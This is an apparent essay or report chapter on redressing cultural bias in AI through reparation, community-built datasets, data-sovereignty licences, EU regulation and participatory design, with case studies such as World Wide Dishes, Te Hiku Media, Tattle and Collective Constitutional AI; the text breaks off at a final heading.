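Davis, Williams and Yang (2021), in *Algorithmic Reparation*, argue that designers should identify the harm done to particular groups and use their systems to undo it, as well as making them fair from now on. They want designers to consider how disadvantages combine, as caste and gender do for a Dalit woman. If a system can't be used to undo the harm, they would abandon it. Most technical work on fairness instead tries to make a system ignore group membership or make equal errors for each group. Davis and colleagues say this work assumes that an unbiased program would produce a just result in an unequal society, an assumption they call "algorithmic idealism".

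For the rent tool, ordinary fairness would mean equal error rates next year, while reparation would also mean reopening the 250 refusals and perhaps processing new requests from those households first. Helping the people the tool wronged is easy to defend, but favouring everyone in group B is more controversial, because some of them lost nothing, and it may be illegal. India's constitution allows the state to reserve government jobs for disadvantaged castes, whereas an American employer that gave applicants extra points for their race would probably break the law.

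The traditional idea of corrective justice is to return victims to the position they were in before the wrong. The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker objects that this makes little sense for people whom society had never treated as equals. Returning Singha to his position before ChatGPT changed his surname would leave him in a society where that surname already counted against him. In *Moral Repair* (2006), Walker argues that wrongdoing damages people's trust that shared rules protect them and their hope that others will follow those rules. To rebuild that trust and hope, she argues, those responsible have to admit what they did, and the wider community has to confirm that it was wrong. If the community ignores the wrong, the victims suffer a second injury, which Walker calls "normative abandonment".

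This explains why the refusal of the $1 million request could hurt more than the loss of the money. Maung Sawyeddollah, a young Rohingya refugee who took part in the request, told Amnesty International, "They refused to acknowledge what they did to us." The same reasoning suggests that a court settlement in which Meta paid but admitted nothing would leave much of the harm unrepaired. Amnesty's list of remedies also includes an apology and a guarantee that the harm won't happen again.

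### Who pays, who receives, and how much?

Many people contribute to a biased answer. For a bank's chatbot, they might include the writers of the web pages it was trained on, the designers of the filters, the developer of the model and the bank that failed to test it. The simplest rule is to make whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply pay for it. That would often be the organisation using the system, but a small charity can't find faults that the developer has hidden from it. Developers could instead all pay into a fund. The United States uses a small tax on each vaccine dose to compensate people injured by vaccines, who don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A similar fund could pay for many small AI harms, though it would fall short of Walker's standard because nobody would have to admit responsibility.

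It is also unclear who should receive money or an apology on behalf of a culture. A payment to "Indian culture" could easily go to organisations run by the upper-caste people whom the models already favour. The Rohingya have no government to represent them, and the plaintiffs in their American case are two anonymous women whom other Rohingya did not choose. Tattle, an Indian project, builds data on online abuse with people who face it. Groups like this might know better what would help, but they have no mandate to settle anyone's claim. A sensible compromise is to pay identifiable victims directly and let communities decide about the rest, with guaranteed seats for women, lower castes and others whom community leaders might overlook.

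Courts already put a monetary value on harms similar to a loss of standing. British employment tribunals award money for injured feelings in discrimination cases, on a published scale from about £1,000 to about £60,000. The sums are somewhat arbitrary, but they are consistent, and victims don't have to show that they lost income. A tribunal could award money for Singha's humiliation in the same way.

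The method works less well for a whole people. The $150 billion in the lawsuit would come to about $214,000 for each of the 700,000 Rohingya who fled in 2017, and the $1 million for education would come to $1.43 each. Amnesty International did not try to estimate the losses. By contrast, the AI company Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated books. Copyright law set a range of damages for each work, and a list of titles showed whom to pay, but no such list exists for the customs, dialects and surnames that a model gets wrong.

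## Does collecting data differently work better?

Some communities have begun to record their own customs and speech so that models can learn about these from people who know them. If this works, it could prevent harms that are hard to compensate for afterwards. But the work is slow and expensive, and somebody has to decide who may use the records.

### Building a dataset like an archive

*Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020) argues that developers should collect data more like archivists, who decide what to document before they look for it.

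An archive has a public mission statement, such as the Schlesinger Library's commitment to documenting women's lives. The archive's collection policy sets out what the staff will accept and where they will search. Archivists judge whether each set of papers fits the mission and is authentic, and they record their decisions. Archivists who break the profession's code of ethics can lose their professional membership.

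Jo and Gebru apply this to WebText, the corpus OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI gathered 8 million documents by following links from Reddit posts that had at least three net upvotes. A 2013 survey had found that American Reddit users were more likely than others to be young, male and urban, so the corpus leaned towards subjects that interested them. Jo and Gebru would add a second collection, with a mission to record the English of Americans who seldom write online. Its staff would look for existing community archives, record oral histories and send self-recording kits to places with little internet access.

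Collecting data differently would reach people whom looser filtering can't help because they never wrote a web page. It could also let them decide how to describe themselves. Mukurtu, a program for Indigenous archives, lets people label their own photographs and recordings, mark sensitive ones and choose who may see them.

Jo and Gebru admit that this approach would be expensive for datasets as large as those used in AI. They suggest that organisations share the cost, as libraries do, though library consortia have drawn criticism for bureaucracy and unequal power among members. Careful selection also gives more power to the people who do it. Archives mostly preserved the papers of governments and elites until the 1960s, when they began to record other people's lives in earnest, so a collection's mission isn't necessarily fair. Jo and Gebru didn't build such a dataset or train a model on one,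 so their case rests on the comparison with archives.

### World Wide Dishes

World Wide Dishes, a collection of 765 dishes from 106 countries with names in 131 languages, put several of these ideas into practice. A South African researcher at Oxford started it in October 2023. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team gathered the dishes.

The organisers built a website with a form, then recruited "community ambassadors" with close ties to each region. Most of the collecting took place in April 2024. The ambassador for Egypt posted repeatedly on social media with little success, then began writing to people individually. The ambassador for Nigeria had run free AI classes in Lagos for more than six years, and thought people contributed because they already trusted her.

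Ambassadors also noticed problems the organisers had missed. People could translate the university's consent form into their own language but still not understand it, so the team wrote a shorter one. Contributors asked for WhatsApp groups instead of mailing lists. The site had to work on slow 2G connections, and 62% of contributors used a phone. For people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who couldn't get online, an ambassador filled in the form.

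The form asked about ingredients, utensils, the time of day people eat a dish and the occasions they make it for. Some of these questions came from community members. Many contributors had grown up eating a dish without learning to cook it and could find little about it online, so they phoned their mothers or grandmothers.

Coverage depended heavily on whom the ambassadors knew. Nigeria had 103 dishes from 22 people and Algeria had 85 from 4, while all 33 dishes from the Philippines came from one person. The Nigerian ambassador saw that the Hausa, one of the country's largest ethnic groups, had sent in few dishes, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to spread the word. Being able to notice such a gap and try to fill it is an advantage over scraping the web, but dishes from one person are still a narrow sample of Filipino food.

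The work took twelve organisers and more than 170 ambassadors and contributors, an average of fewer than five dishes per person. The organisers held regular online sessions to explain copyright, because people kept uploading pictures they had found on the web. They still had to delete images whose licences they couldn't confirm, and lost some cultural knowledge as a result.

The project had no money to pay contributors, and some ambassadors felt uneasy about asking friends to work for nothing. Hall and colleagues also worry that their appeal may have left volunteers less free to refuse if they believed AI would ignore their culture unless they helped. The team published the dataset openly, so contributors have little say over what others do with it.

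### What the dishes revealed about image generators

The project found dishes that web data had missed. In *The World Wide Recipe*, Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024) compared their 765 dishes with the 2,414 in World Cuisines, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia and its sister sites. They found no match for 462 of their dishes, though differences in spelling may have inflated that number. World Cuisines distinguished ten kinds of Italian stuffed pasta but had a single entry for "pottage", which it linked to many countries and illustrated with a potato and truffle dish. Contributors to the project from Nigeria had listed three separate pottages.

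Magomere and colleagues then prompted three image generators with dish names and asked people from each country to judge the pictures. The table shows how often the pictures were of the right dish.

| | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 5% | 29% | 10% |
| Cameroon | 19% | 15% | 3% |
| Kenya | 23% | 39% | 16% |
| Nigeria | 18% | 16% | 4% |
| South Africa | 32% | 54% | 16% |
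| United States | 77% | 83% | 42% |

When the generators couldn't depict an African dish accurately, they tended to draw a generic soup or stew, often in a rough clay bowl. Reviewers described 31.5% of the Nigerian images as disturbing, compared with 3.1% of the American ones. DALL-E also refused to draw *maharagwe ya nazi*, a dish of kidney beans in coconut milk from Kenya and Tanzania, presumably because a safety filter mistakenly flagged *nazi*, the Swahili word for coconut.

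These generators date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones may do better. Many of the dish names were in local languages, so the generators might have drawn some dishes correctly if given a description instead. Reviewers judged only their own country's food, and some countries' reviewers may have been stricter than others, but a difference in strictness is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 83% and 16%.

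The human reviewers caught a difference that an automatic measure missed. The measure linked pictures of both African and North American food with words such as "greasy" and "weird", even though American reviewers had mostly approved of the pictures of their own food. World Wide Dishes is therefore good evidence that community data can expose faults, but not that it can repair them, because the team built the dataset for testing and didn't retrain a generator on it.

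### Who looks after Māori speech?

Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has gone further and built its own models. It has archived its broadcasts since 1990 and has also asked the public to record sentences in Māori. According to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022), about 2,500 people gave it 310 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku had promised to act as guardian of the recordings, which the speakers would still own.

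The word error rate of the station's Māori speech recognition fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, according to Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*. Te Hiku also switched to a better type of model in that time, so the extra data doesn't explain all of the improvement. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the system is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for bilingual speech.

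Few communities could copy this. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) lists $15 million in funding among Te Hiku's achievements, and the station started with decades of recordings that other communities don't have.

Te Hiku's promise to its speakers is an example of data sovereignty, a community's authority over how others collect and use its data. The best-known statement of the idea is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. The Alliance wrote them to complement the earlier FAIR principles, under which scientists try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The FAIR principles make data easier to share but don't cover whether the people the data describes want others to have it.

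### What the licences permit

Principles alone don't bind anyone, so some communities have written them into licences. Ordinary open licences give everyone the same rights. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) object in *The Esethu Framework* that equal rights favour companies that already have the money and computers to use the data. The communities that supplied it may get nothing. *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* makes the related point that people who let someone record their speech can lose control over how others use it.

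Three licences deal with this in different ways:

- Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licences take their name from the Māori word for guardianship. Kukutai (2024) explains that anyone who wants to connect to the station's speech software must sign a binding agreement. It forbids them to use the software for surveillance or tracking, to build collections of Māori text or speech, or to mine Māori data. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, for its transcription tool, also bans building Māori language models with the tool, and leaves people as guardians of whatever they upload. With its pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media is itself the guardian and may use people's recordings to improve its own models.
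- The Esethu licence lets anyone copy and adapt the data for research and other non-commercial purposes, if they give credit and share their version on the same terms. Commercial users need a separate licence, which is free for African organisations. Everyone else pays, and the money must go towards new data in isiXhosa or another African language.
- The Nwulite Obodo licence lets people in developing countries use, change and share data without paying royalties, but only within those countries. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* adds that users from elsewhere owe the African owners royalties or some other benefit. Both groups must keep the same licence on any modified version.

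The Kaitiakitanga licences mainly control what people do with the data or tools, while the other two mainly control who profits, which matters if the worry is misuse. Esethu's published terms don't mention surveillance, so an African company that wanted to monitor isiXhosa phone calls might be able to use the recordings free of charge. Under Esethu's terms, a company is African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, so a foreign firm might also qualify through a subsidiary in Nairobi.

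All three are hard to enforce. The first Esethu dataset is available on a public website, and it would be hard to prove from a finished model that its developer had trained on those ten hours of speech. Te Hiku has more control because it keeps its recordings on its own servers and requires a signature.

Rajab and colleagues hope that licence fees will pay for growth, and project that their 10 hours of speech could become 893 within a year. Their starting assumption is that monthly revenue equals 1% of the cost of the original dataset and rises by 20% each quarter. Over twelve months that comes to

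3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.73%) ≈ 16%

of the original cost, which at the same price would buy less than two more hours. The projection must therefore depend on much lower costs or much higher revenue, and Rajab and colleagues don't report any actual sales.

### Larger collections and regional models

Other projects have collected far more than ten hours. African Next Voices, funded by the Gates Foundation, recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. In 2024, India's IndicVoices had 7,348 hours from 16,237 people in 22 languages, though less than a quarter of it was transcribed. In February 2026, Google and several African institutions published WAXAL, with about 1,250 hours of transcribed speech in 21 languages. Its licence allows free commercial use by anyone who gives credit. This helps a small company in Kampala, but it also gives every other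 company the same access, which Rajab and colleagues criticise.

The size of a dataset can hide how little of it people wrote. Hall and colleagues admire Aya, a project with contributors in 119 countries that produced 513 million examples in 114 languages. The project made most of these by reformatting or machine-translating existing datasets. Volunteers wrote or edited about 204,000, or 0.04%, and these are the most likely to contain something new about a culture.

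Governments and companies have also begun to build regional language models. Chile's national AI centre launched Latam-GPT in February 2026, after gathering text from partners across Latin America. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, makes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the first version from scratch on text that was 13% Southeast Asian, compared with about 0.5% for Llama 2. The Indian company Sarvam built one model on top of a model from the French company Mistral, and reported an average gain of about 20% on Indian-language tests. It followed this in 2026 with models trained from scratch.

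Building on someone else's model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. Latam-GPT builds on Meta's Llama 3.1, and later versions of SEA-LION start from models by Meta, Google or Alibaba. But regional developers then add their text only after the original developer has trained the model mostly on English. Local development doesn't guarantee local values either, since the Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

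### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to train and test them on data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases and gaps in the data, and take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system.

If the city with the rent tool were in the EU, the EU's AI Act would require the supplier to check that the households in the training data resembled those in the city. Data from a country where few people support cousins or nephews would probably fall short. The Act presumes that a system meets its requirement about place and setting if the developer trained and tested it on data from where it will be used. Article 10 also lets developers process sensitive details such as ethnic origin, under strict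 conditions, when they can't detect or correct a bias without them. This could help with groups that nobody currently counts.

The Act doesn't define "sufficiently" representative. Article 10 also doesn't apply directly to the pretraining data of general-purpose models. Their developers only have to publish a summary of what they trained on, so a company that builds a hiring tool on such a model may know little about the model's training text.

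Article 10 is one of the high-risk rules that EU lawmakers have moved to delay. It would apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Nobody will be able to tell for some time whether it changes what data developers collect.

### Before and after

The best test of new data is to train the same model with and without it. Rajab and colleagues did this with an existing speech recogniser from Meta. Training it on isiXhosa speech lowered its word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%. The test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people. All eight speakers in the dataset were 40 or younger and read aloud from a government magazine, so the result may not hold for older speakers or for conversation.

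Researchers from Masakhane, a volunteer network that develops technology for African languages, found something similar with text. Their 2022 paper *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way* reports that the most effective way to adapt large models to new African languages and subjects was to fine-tune them on small amounts of high-quality translations.

For culture more broadly, the best evidence comes from *No Filter*, a 2024 study of image models by Pouget and colleagues. They found that limiting training data to English captions made models worse at recognising cultural content and images from poorer households. Training first on captions from around the world and then on English ones improved cultural understanding without lowering scores on standard tests. This fits with Ananthram and colleagues' finding that models whose pretraining included more Chinese were less biased.

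Better data can therefore make a system work better for people it used to serve badly, but there is less reason to expect it to remove stereotypes. Jo and Gebru distinguish representational bias, where the data differs from the world, from historical bias, where the data accurately records an unjust world. Careful collection can correct representational bias, but even a perfect survey of Indian workplaces would show Dalits cleaning sewers far more often than running laboratories, and a model trained on it could reproduce that pattern. Post-training can also make what is a modest majority in the data appear in nearly all of the output.

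### Can a small collection make a difference?

New datasets may also be too small to matter. If a community collected 50 million tokens of text and a developer added them to a corpus of 10 trillion, they would make up about one token in every 200,000. Repeating them four times would raise the share to only about one in 50,000. Naous and Xu found that models often do poorly with very rare names, and a dish in World Wide Dishes may have a single entry.

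A developer can get round this by using the new data in fine-tuning, where it might make up half of the training data at that stage. The isiXhosa recordings made a difference because Rajab and colleagues used them for fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can have unwanted effects on groups it leaves out, as Bielik's Chinese results showed.

Te Hiku had this problem with a corpus it controlled. Native speakers in its region often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like "hakarongo". The station's model had always spelled such words correctly, but a new version began to break them up, writing *whakamua* ("forward") as the meaningless "haka mua". Leoni and colleagues suspected that the cause was 930 hours of English that the team had added to help with bilingual speech, since an "h" sound in English is nearly always spelled with an "h".

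The new version had a lower word error rate, so a team that looked only at that number might have released it. Te Hiku's language specialists read the transcripts and refused to release it. The team fixed the fault by adding about 90 hours of recordings with more regional variety and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that mixed the two languages. Because it added both at once, we can't tell how much the recordings helped on their own. The case suggests that a fairly small amount of the right data can help if somebody knows what is missing.

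### Being easier to recognise

More accurate data about a group can also make the group easier to watch. Jo and Gebru reproduce a page from a December 1941 issue of *LIFE* magazine, published just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, which used annotated photographs to teach Americans to tell Japanese people from Chinese people. A large set of faces labelled by ethnicity would let a computer make the same distinction. Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020), in *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, warn that attempts to balance a dataset can lead to unethical data collection. They quote the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who asks what it means to be included, and so easier to identify, in an unjust society.

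However, a system's mistakes don't reliably protect people from it. Rite Aid's face recognition harmed people by misidentifying them, and a police force may act on a bad transcript of a phone call as readily as on a good one. The danger depends mostly on who has the system and what they want it for. A Tamil speech recogniser that writes captions could need the same recordings as one that monitors calls, so the case for collecting them is stronger when speakers can refuse to let their recordings be used for monitoring. Te Hiku tries to give speakers that power through its licence.

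### Staying out

Some communities would rather not supply data to large AI companies. When OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that handles Māori, the station Te Hiku Media didn't welcome the better coverage. Its *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to its evaluation of Whisper, which describes the model as a case of colonisation. The station objected partly because an outside company had taken the language without asking the people it belongs to, and on this view a more accurate model can be a further wrong.

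If a community keeps its language out of training data, its speakers may have to use English with their phone or their bank, and children may come to associate the language with the past. Keeping it out also works only if others cooperate, because a developer can still copy whatever is already on the web. Members of the community may also disagree with each other. A young speaker who wants captions in Māori could reasonably resent elders who turn them down, so how a community reaches the decision matters as well as what it decides.

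Communities can take a middle course between publishing everything and refusing altogether. At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan built a synthetic voice in a regional dialect of Māori from thousands of sentences read by a respected authority on the language. According to the university's *A voice for the future*, listeners find it difficult to tell the synthetic voice from the real speaker. Anyone who had the model could therefore make her appear to say almost anything. Keegan has decided not to release it and is discussing with three tribes how they could become its guardians. The tribes could still let a school or broadcaster use the voice later, but nobody could recall the model once thousands of people had downloaded it.

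## Does participatory design give affected communities control?

Participatory design aims to let the people an AI system affects help decide what it does, beyond supplying data or opinions. A community can supply data and still have no say in what the system does. The contributors to World Wide Dishes, for example, described their food but couldn't control what others did with the descriptions.

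### From the workplace to the ladder

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when workers helped design the technology they would use in their jobs. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, traces it to workplace democracy movements, which treated technology design as a struggle over power. Large American companies took up the method in the 1970s and 1980s for commercial reasons. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), makers of office technology involved users to improve their products and save time and money. Customers got better products, but the people who took part didn't necessarily benefit and were very unlikely to gain any power.

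In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban policy, published a "ladder of citizen participation" that distinguishes these cases. It has eight rungs in three groups. The table applies the ladder to the city's rent tool from earlier.

| Group | Rungs, from the bottom up | With the rent tool |
|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | The city holds meetings to win tenants over |
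| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | The city explains the tool, asks for opinions, or gives tenants a few seats on a committee that officials control |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | The city needs the tenants' agreement to change the tool, or the tenants run it themselves |

Tenants have real power only if they can make a decision that the city dislikes. But the ladder ranks participation by people's share of the power over a decision, regardless of how much the decision matters. A village that runs its own speech recogniser is on the top rung, while a thousand people whose opinions change one rule in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users are near the middle, even though they may do more good.

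### Where people take part

Mushkani built an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects from documents public in early 2026. The United States (35), Britain (16), Canada (13) and Kenya (7) account for more than half of them, while Asia has only 11 and Latin America 7. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, so a project documented only in Hindi or Portuguese would probably be missing. The atlas is therefore better evidence of where documents are easy to find than of where participation is common.

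Mushkani also recorded the stages at which people took part. A project can count at several stages.

| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| Deciding what problem to solve | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Collecting data | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Training the model | 16 |
| Developing the model | 9 |

Participants may have had power despite the low numbers at the bottom. When a team builds a tool from scratch, the most important choice may be what problem it should solve. But many teams now build on a general-purpose model, whose developer has already chosen the languages, filters and raters. People who join at that point can decide how to use the model, but its cultural defaults are already in place.

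The atlas classes 39 projects as community-led and only 6 as public consultation, which would put most of the field high on Arnstein's ladder. This is partly because Mushkani left out projects that had no documented way for participants to influence decisions, and concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work. The commercial products most people use hardly appear.

In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined 37 AI projects, including some in which people took part only as data workers. People mostly participated when teams were building datasets or monitoring a finished system. Researchers usually started the recruitment, and they tended to recruit either the system's users or the people who labelled its data. This could easily leave out the people the system makes decisions about. One team building a tool for health workers, for example, did not include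 patients. Many projects did not record how they had found their participants, so outsiders can't check whom they missed.

### Documenting abuse with the people who face it

Tattle, an Indian group that builds datasets on online abuse, gives its contributors more influence than most projects do. In *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) followed two of Tattle's datasets from April to December 2024. Chandhiramowuli also helped Tattle work out its principles for pay and governance, so the paper is partly an insider's account.

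Tattle's dataset lists more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. People from four feminist media organisations added to it and labelled the entries together in weekly video calls. It also records how severe each slur is and whether people use it casually, information that the blocklist Google used for C4 lacked and that could help a filter distinguish abuse from conversation.

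The other dataset consists of 2,000 Hindi prompts about hate and sexual crime that test whether a language model responds safely. Tattle made it for ML Commons, a consortium of companies and academics that produces standard tests. Twenty-three people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, developed the prompts in six 90-minute workshops. Because the material was distressing, Tattle opened the documents only during the workshops and offered everyone counselling.

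Tattle's contributors changed the categories as well as filling them in. They pointed out that some sexual slurs also demean sex work as an occupation, and proposed the new label "profession". They also argued for replacing "sex-related crimes" with "sexual violence". Ordinary raters have to apply a client's guidelines and seldom get to change the categories. The contributors reached the rung of partnership on the content of the datasets.

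Pay was harder to settle. Tattle paid 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate for data work in India, and later shared out leftover money worth another 932 rupees per workshop. One contributor, an assistant professor, called the money "like a gift or a prize", but a technology policy consultant who had worked on an earlier dataset turned the project down because the pay was too low. An equal rate means different things to people with and without a salary. The rate also made Tattle look expensive. ML Commons accepted its proposal as a pilot, but Tattle doubted that anyone would fund a much larger dataset made this way.

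Nobody has settled who should control the results. Social media companies that neglected Indian languages for years could use the slur list, and Tattle has to decide whether to give it to them, sell it to them or withhold it. If Tattle sells it, the contributors might deserve royalties. Contributors might also want the right to withdraw their entries or forbid certain uses.

Tattle wanted to make these decisions collectively, but most contributors thought Tattle should make them. Some, such as journalists who had faced physical violence, had more urgent worries. Most of those who gave an opinion favoured letting the platforms have the list free if it would protect even a few more people, but one contributor pressed for tighter control over the licence. On ownership, the contributors were closer to being consulted than to being in control, partly because they didn't ask for more. They had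 no power over the platforms. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, who draw on Walker's account of moral repair, argue that including people in a dataset doesn't make amends to them unless they can also hold the companies to account.

### Asking the public about a model's values

Other researchers have asked the public how a general-purpose chatbot should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an online vote that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, held in 2023. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's Community Alignment dataset, for which people repeatedly chose the best of four answers.

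| | Collective Constitutional AI | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | United States | 75, by place of birth | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Result | 38,252 votes on rules | 8,011 rated conversations | 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English |
| Change to a product | One principle added to Claude 3 | None reported | None reported |

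Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles. A grading model selects which of two answers better fits a principle, and training rewards that answer. In a 2023 experiment, Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's through the platform Polis. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race. It also excluded people who had not recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family.

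Polis found two groups of people who tended to vote alike, with 708 and 386 members. The researchers then scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus",

GAC = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B).

If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would score 0.57. That is below the cut-off of 0.723, so the statement would fail even though about 83% of all voters supported it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, calls the process a kind of majority rule. This is a little unfair, because the larger group couldn't pass a statement that the smaller one disliked.

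The same formula also excluded both sides of a disagreement that is important for cultural bias. One proposal put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups. Their exclusion presumably left the rest of the model's training to determine how it weighs a person's wishes against their family's.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The public model showed less bias on the BBQ test, although Anthropic's post about the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, calls the difference small. The public model's answers to opinion questions were slightly less like those of every American political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. People may well want a chatbot that doesn't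 give opinions, so a model that follows the public's rules can match their survey answers less closely.

Both models were experiments. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company then added one principle from the vote to the constitution for its product, Claude. The principle is that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, and Anthropic credits this principle with reducing stereotypes. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the company consulted outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy for a later constitution.

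Average satisfaction can make an unrepresentative panel look like an improvement even when some groups do worse. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues simulated a society that has to use a single model. They gave everyone the model that a random sample of participants rated highest, then checked how satisfied the others would be. Americans were more satisfied on average when 100 white Americans chose the model than when a representative 100 did, but non-white Americans were less satisfied.

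No model pleased most people. When Americans saw the most popular model beside three others, they picked it only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Kirk and colleagues did not train a model on their data. They paid participants £9 an hour and admit that participation "remains thin", because the people whose feedback improves these models don't usually share in the profits.

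Zhang and colleagues found a problem that better recruitment can't solve. They first asked 15,000 people in the five countries to choose among answers written to express different values. Someone coping with a loss, for example, might prefer an answer that affirms their faith or one that doesn't mention religion. People disagreed widely within every country. The English answers of 21 leading models matched only 41% of people's preferences, because all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression.

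In any project where people choose among answers that a model wrote, whoever generates the answers limits what the public can say, because raters can't prefer an answer that never appears. When models produced four answers to the same question in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues instead told the model to write four answers representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

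They also fine-tuned two Llama models to favour particular values. Versions trained on ordinary answers did about as well as chance against the originals, while those trained on the more varied answers won roughly 70% to 90% of the comparisons. But GPT-4o both labelled the training answers and judged the results. The experiment shows that varied options make a value easier to teach, but it doesn't measure how training on the 3,603 participants' choices would change a model.

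Those participants earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. The larger survey matched its Indian respondents to the population by age, gender, education and region, but not by caste or religion, and was available to them only in Hindi or English.

OpenAI has used a similar exercise to change its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models are meant to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how the models should behave and compared their views with the document. Participants mostly agreed with it, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is still investing in this kind of feedback.

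These projects gave participants at most a consultative role in the products people use. Anthropic and OpenAI chose whom to ask and which answers to adopt, while the participants in PRISM and Community Alignment had no promise that any company would act on their feedback. The vote came closer to delegated power over Anthropic's experimental model, because a formula determined which statements were included. But the organisers had first cut 1,127 statements to 275, and they merged and reworded the ones they kept.

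### The charge of participation-washing

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make its decisions look legitimate but gives them little or no influence. They note that "participation" covers very different relationships. Many people work for AI systems without knowing it or being paid, for instance when they identify pictures to prove to a website that they are human. Others are consulted briefly and never hear what became of their views. Sloane and colleagues contrast both with participation as justice, a long partnership that benefits everyone involved.

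They also doubt that real participation fits the way AI companies make money. A company profits by selling one product in many places without its costs rising as fast, whereas participation has to begin again in each place. A workshop in Nairobi might improve the first version of a chatbot, but the company can't learn much from it about users in Lima. As the product spreads, the people who helped design it lose influence over it.

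Chandhiramowuli and colleagues describe Meta's Trusted Partner programme, in which organisations that represent people at risk report dangerous posts to the company. Some partners reviewed the programme and found it short of resources. They carried much of the work and risk, and Meta made no commitment to act on their reports. This arrangement counts as tokenism on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) compares such cases with Arnstein's account of how institutions co-opt the people they claim to involve.

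The simplest reply to the charge is that weak participation can still help. A disabled person benefits from a more considerate answer even if disabled people didn't control the process that led to it. Many of Tattle's contributors reasoned similarly when they said they would let platforms use their list for free.

Huang and colleagues also appeal to fairness, citing the philosopher Iason Gabriel to suggest that people who disagree about values may accept the outcome of a procedure that gives everyone an equal voice. This would be more persuasive if the outcome bound the company, but Anthropic was free to use one principle and leave out the rest. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes the better point that the public can read and debate a written constitution, whereas the choices of anonymous raters stay hidden. Anthropic also published the data from the vote and a list of the judgement calls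 its staff had made, so critics can see where the public's influence stopped.

Another reply is that participation depends on the people who organise it. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) studies how "participation brokers", who bring developers and participants together, manage the difference in power between the two. A good broker might stop a developer from ignoring what participants say. But Kim and colleagues observe that brokers themselves have a great deal of power over who takes part and how.

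The critics are right that most of these exercises give people influence without control. They shouldn't be called democratic, but that is no reason to stop consulting people. To tell useful consultation from a show, Mushkani sensibly suggests that every project should at least record who took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced and how their input reached those decisions. A company that can't point to any effect of its consultation probably deserves to be accused of putting on a show. Anthropic can point to one sentence in Claude 3's constitution.

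### Who speaks for a divided community?

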